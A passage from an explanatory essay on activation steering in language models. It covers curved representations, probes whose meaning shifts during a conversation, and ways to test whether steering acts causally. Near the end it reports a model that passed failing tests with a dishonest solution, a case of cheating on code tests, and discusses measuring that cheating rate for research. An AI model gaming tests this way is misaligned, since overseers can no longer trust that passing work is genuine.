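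A method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which imitates the changes that a prompt makes to activations, then beat prompting at one layer of each Gemma-2 model. With this method, the smaller model expressed the concept more strongly than with prompting but answered the question less well. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reported that prompting still beat its new method on AxBench, but that the method beat prompting on three other tests, covering truthfulness, personality and emotion, in all three models tested. The best steering methods of 2026 can therefore compete with prompting, but which works better depends on the task.

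These scores are weak evidence of whether a direction represents a causal variable. A high score on AxBench means that a steered model can mention a concept, such as baseball, in a relevant and fluent answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that the benchmark checks for unintended changes only by measuring relevance and fluency. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) considers it an open question whether anyone can control a model's behaviour systematically and predictably.

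We could also use prompting to test steering. If we tell a model that a patient smokes, its predicted risk of cancer should rise. We could compare this rise with the rise from steering along the smoking vector, and compare how each method changes predictions of the patient's age, language and other diseases. If both methods produced the same predicted probability of smoking but different predicted risks of cancer, steering would be changing something other than the model's estimate of whether the patient smokes.

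### When the same push has different effects

The same steering vector can work on some prompts and fail on others. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the results also depend on the concept and on the examples used to build the vector. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed predicting whether steering will work from how well a model's activations separate examples with the concept from those without it. But according to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, later work found that such measures don't always match steering results.

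The paper's own explanation is that concepts interfere with one another. Let r be the representation of the model's ordinary answer to a prompt, and r_c that of a fluent answer that mentions baseball. The ideal push for this prompt is

v_d = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

where each a is the fixed direction of a concept and each α is the amount by which that concept changes. An answer about baseball may also be more informal and more American, so several concepts usually contribute. Each contribution has a part along v_d and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel, because the contributions add up to v_d.

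A vector built from other prompts usually doesn't point exactly along v_d. Its component along v_d is the axis of a cylinder, and the paper summarises the rest by its position in a plane perpendicular to that axis. If this remainder contains more of the target concept than of all the other concepts combined, it helps the target concept appear. Otherwise, the remainder can delay or suppress the target concept. Two vectors at the same angle to v_d can therefore have different effects.

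The paper proves that v_d and the steering vector don't determine which case applies if there are more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could be one unit each of the first two concepts or about 1.41 units of the third. A method that also used other information about the prompt might still predict the result.

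The researchers tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 7B. For each prompt, they reduced the part of the steering vector perpendicular to v_d. The concept then needed a stronger push to appear, but the text stayed coherent for longer. The theory predicts both effects. But shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, so a weaker push could explain them too. A random perpendicular part of the same length would be a useful control.

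They also compared pairs of prompts. If v_d determined the best direction in the plane, prompts with similar v_d should need pushes of similar strength. The correlation was −0.034. This agrees with the theory, but a noisy measure of when a concept first appears would also give a low correlation.

In one prompt that the researchers examined closely, moving further along the axis made the target answer steadily more likely for some directions within the plane, but less likely overall for others. If this is common, an average improvement across prompts can hide many cases in which steering has the opposite effect. A hospital that steered a model towards "smoker" could then find that the predicted risk of cancer rose for some patients and fell for others, even if smoking always raises the risk in the data.

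### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line can also fail because some representations are curved. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint of the arc, however, is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths in Llama-3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the same questions. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path and measured how far the resulting outputs were from the second curve. Lower numbers in the last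 two columns mean more natural outputs:

| Concept | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Correlation with output distances, curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | Distance from natural outputs, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

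The first two columns of numbers show how well distances between activations match distances between outputs when activation distance is measured in a straight line or along the curve. As activations were steered along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday and then through the following days in order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes how the model could favour words that weren't days near the middle of the straight path.

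Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve without requiring the activations to follow theirs. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The activation curve therefore seems to reflect how these activations affect the output, though less completely for ages.

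The straight path and the path around the circle start and end at the same activations, so a straight push of exactly the right length can still turn Monday into Thursday. The difference matters at intermediate strengths and when the push starts from another day. For example, the vector from Monday to Thursday doesn't move Friday three days forward, because it points in the wrong direction for that part of the circle. The circle still lies in a plane, so this result is compatible with the broader definition of a linear representation.

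A more complex example tested whether steering could change one variable without changing another. The researchers gave the model long sequences of words that followed a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, with one word for each position, and fitted a curved surface to the model's activations. When they steered along one coordinate of the surface, the predicted position moved smoothly along its row. Steering along the other coordinate changed the row but not the column. Steering in a straight line made the predicted position jump. Two variables can therefore be controlled separately even if neither has one fixed direction.

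Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar pattern in a video model of a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The model is a small recurrent network that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action. When they steered the car's position along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. When they steered along the straight path, the car was blurred or its position was unclear, and then it jumped to its destination. The frames are better evidence than the accompanying measure of the model's beliefs about position, which was likely to match the shape of the activations because the researchers calculated it from the distances between them.

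The video model would also allow a test of propagation, because the car's equations of motion are known. A researcher could steer the model to place the car halfway up the slope, let the model predict the following frames without further steering, and compare the car's motion with the equations. If the model represents position as a cause of later motion, the car should roll back at the right speed when no one presses the accelerator.

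### Directions that change during a conversation

A vector may also stop representing the concept it is labeled with. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer, then trained a linear probe to predict from the activation at "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was true.

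In their first test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe rated false answers as truer than true ones. This suggested that the probe had learned to identify the answer the model should give, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the new probe had to recognise true answers in both settings.

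The new probe also failed in longer conversations. In one, a model gradually came to describe itself as conscious, and in another it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe's ratings had reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Its ratings of basic science facts stayed roughly the same, so general confusion doesn't explain the reversal.

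Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect on Gemma, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker one. When two sides argued about whether they were conscious, the ratings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues suggest the representation may change to fit the role the model is playing.

We can't determine exactly what changed from a fixed probe. The direction might now represent something else, or it might always have represented what the current character would accept as true, in which case the original label, "factual", was wrong. Either way, steering along it won't reliably make answers true. Lampinen and colleagues also report that steering along such a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

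Models may also recover from steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B could sometimes detect that steering had taken it off topic and correct itself. In one test, they steered the model towards body positions while it answered a mathematics question. Effects measured over a long answer therefore combine the steering with the model's response to its own earlier words, so the first few tokens may give a cleaner test of what the vector does.

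### Testing whether effects follow causes

Most of these experiments measure whether a target behaviour changes, and some also measure side effects. To test propagation, a researcher also needs a prediction of which other beliefs should change and by how much. In the small transformers with a hidden common cause, Bayes's rule supplied that prediction. There is no equation for how much desperation should increase cheating, but data from unsteered runs could provide a standard of comparison.

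In one unsteered run, Sofroniew and colleagues saw activation along the "desperate" vector rise as the model's code kept failing its tests, and fall after a dishonest solution passed. A researcher could record the activation in thousands of such runs and calculate the rate of cheating at each level. Steering a model to the same level should then produce a similar rate, unless something else affects both the activation and the cheating. Failed tests might, since they raise the activation and may also directly make cheating more likely, because the model has evidence that honest solutions don't work. The researcher should therefore compare runs with the same number of failures. Otherwise, steering could appear too weak only because the unsteered cheating rates include the direct effect of failed tests.

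We could use the Tylenol prompts to test whether steering works like evidence or like an intervention. A dangerous dose affects the emotion vectors, which affect the model's behavior, so the emotion may be an intermediate step between the dose and the behavior. Suppose a user reports an ordinary dose, and we steer the model towards "afraid" while it processes the message. The reply may become more urgent whether steering works like evidence or like an intervention. If it works like evidence, the model should also rate the dose as more dangerous, because fear is a sign of danger. If it works like an intervention on fear alone, the model should still rate the dose as safe.
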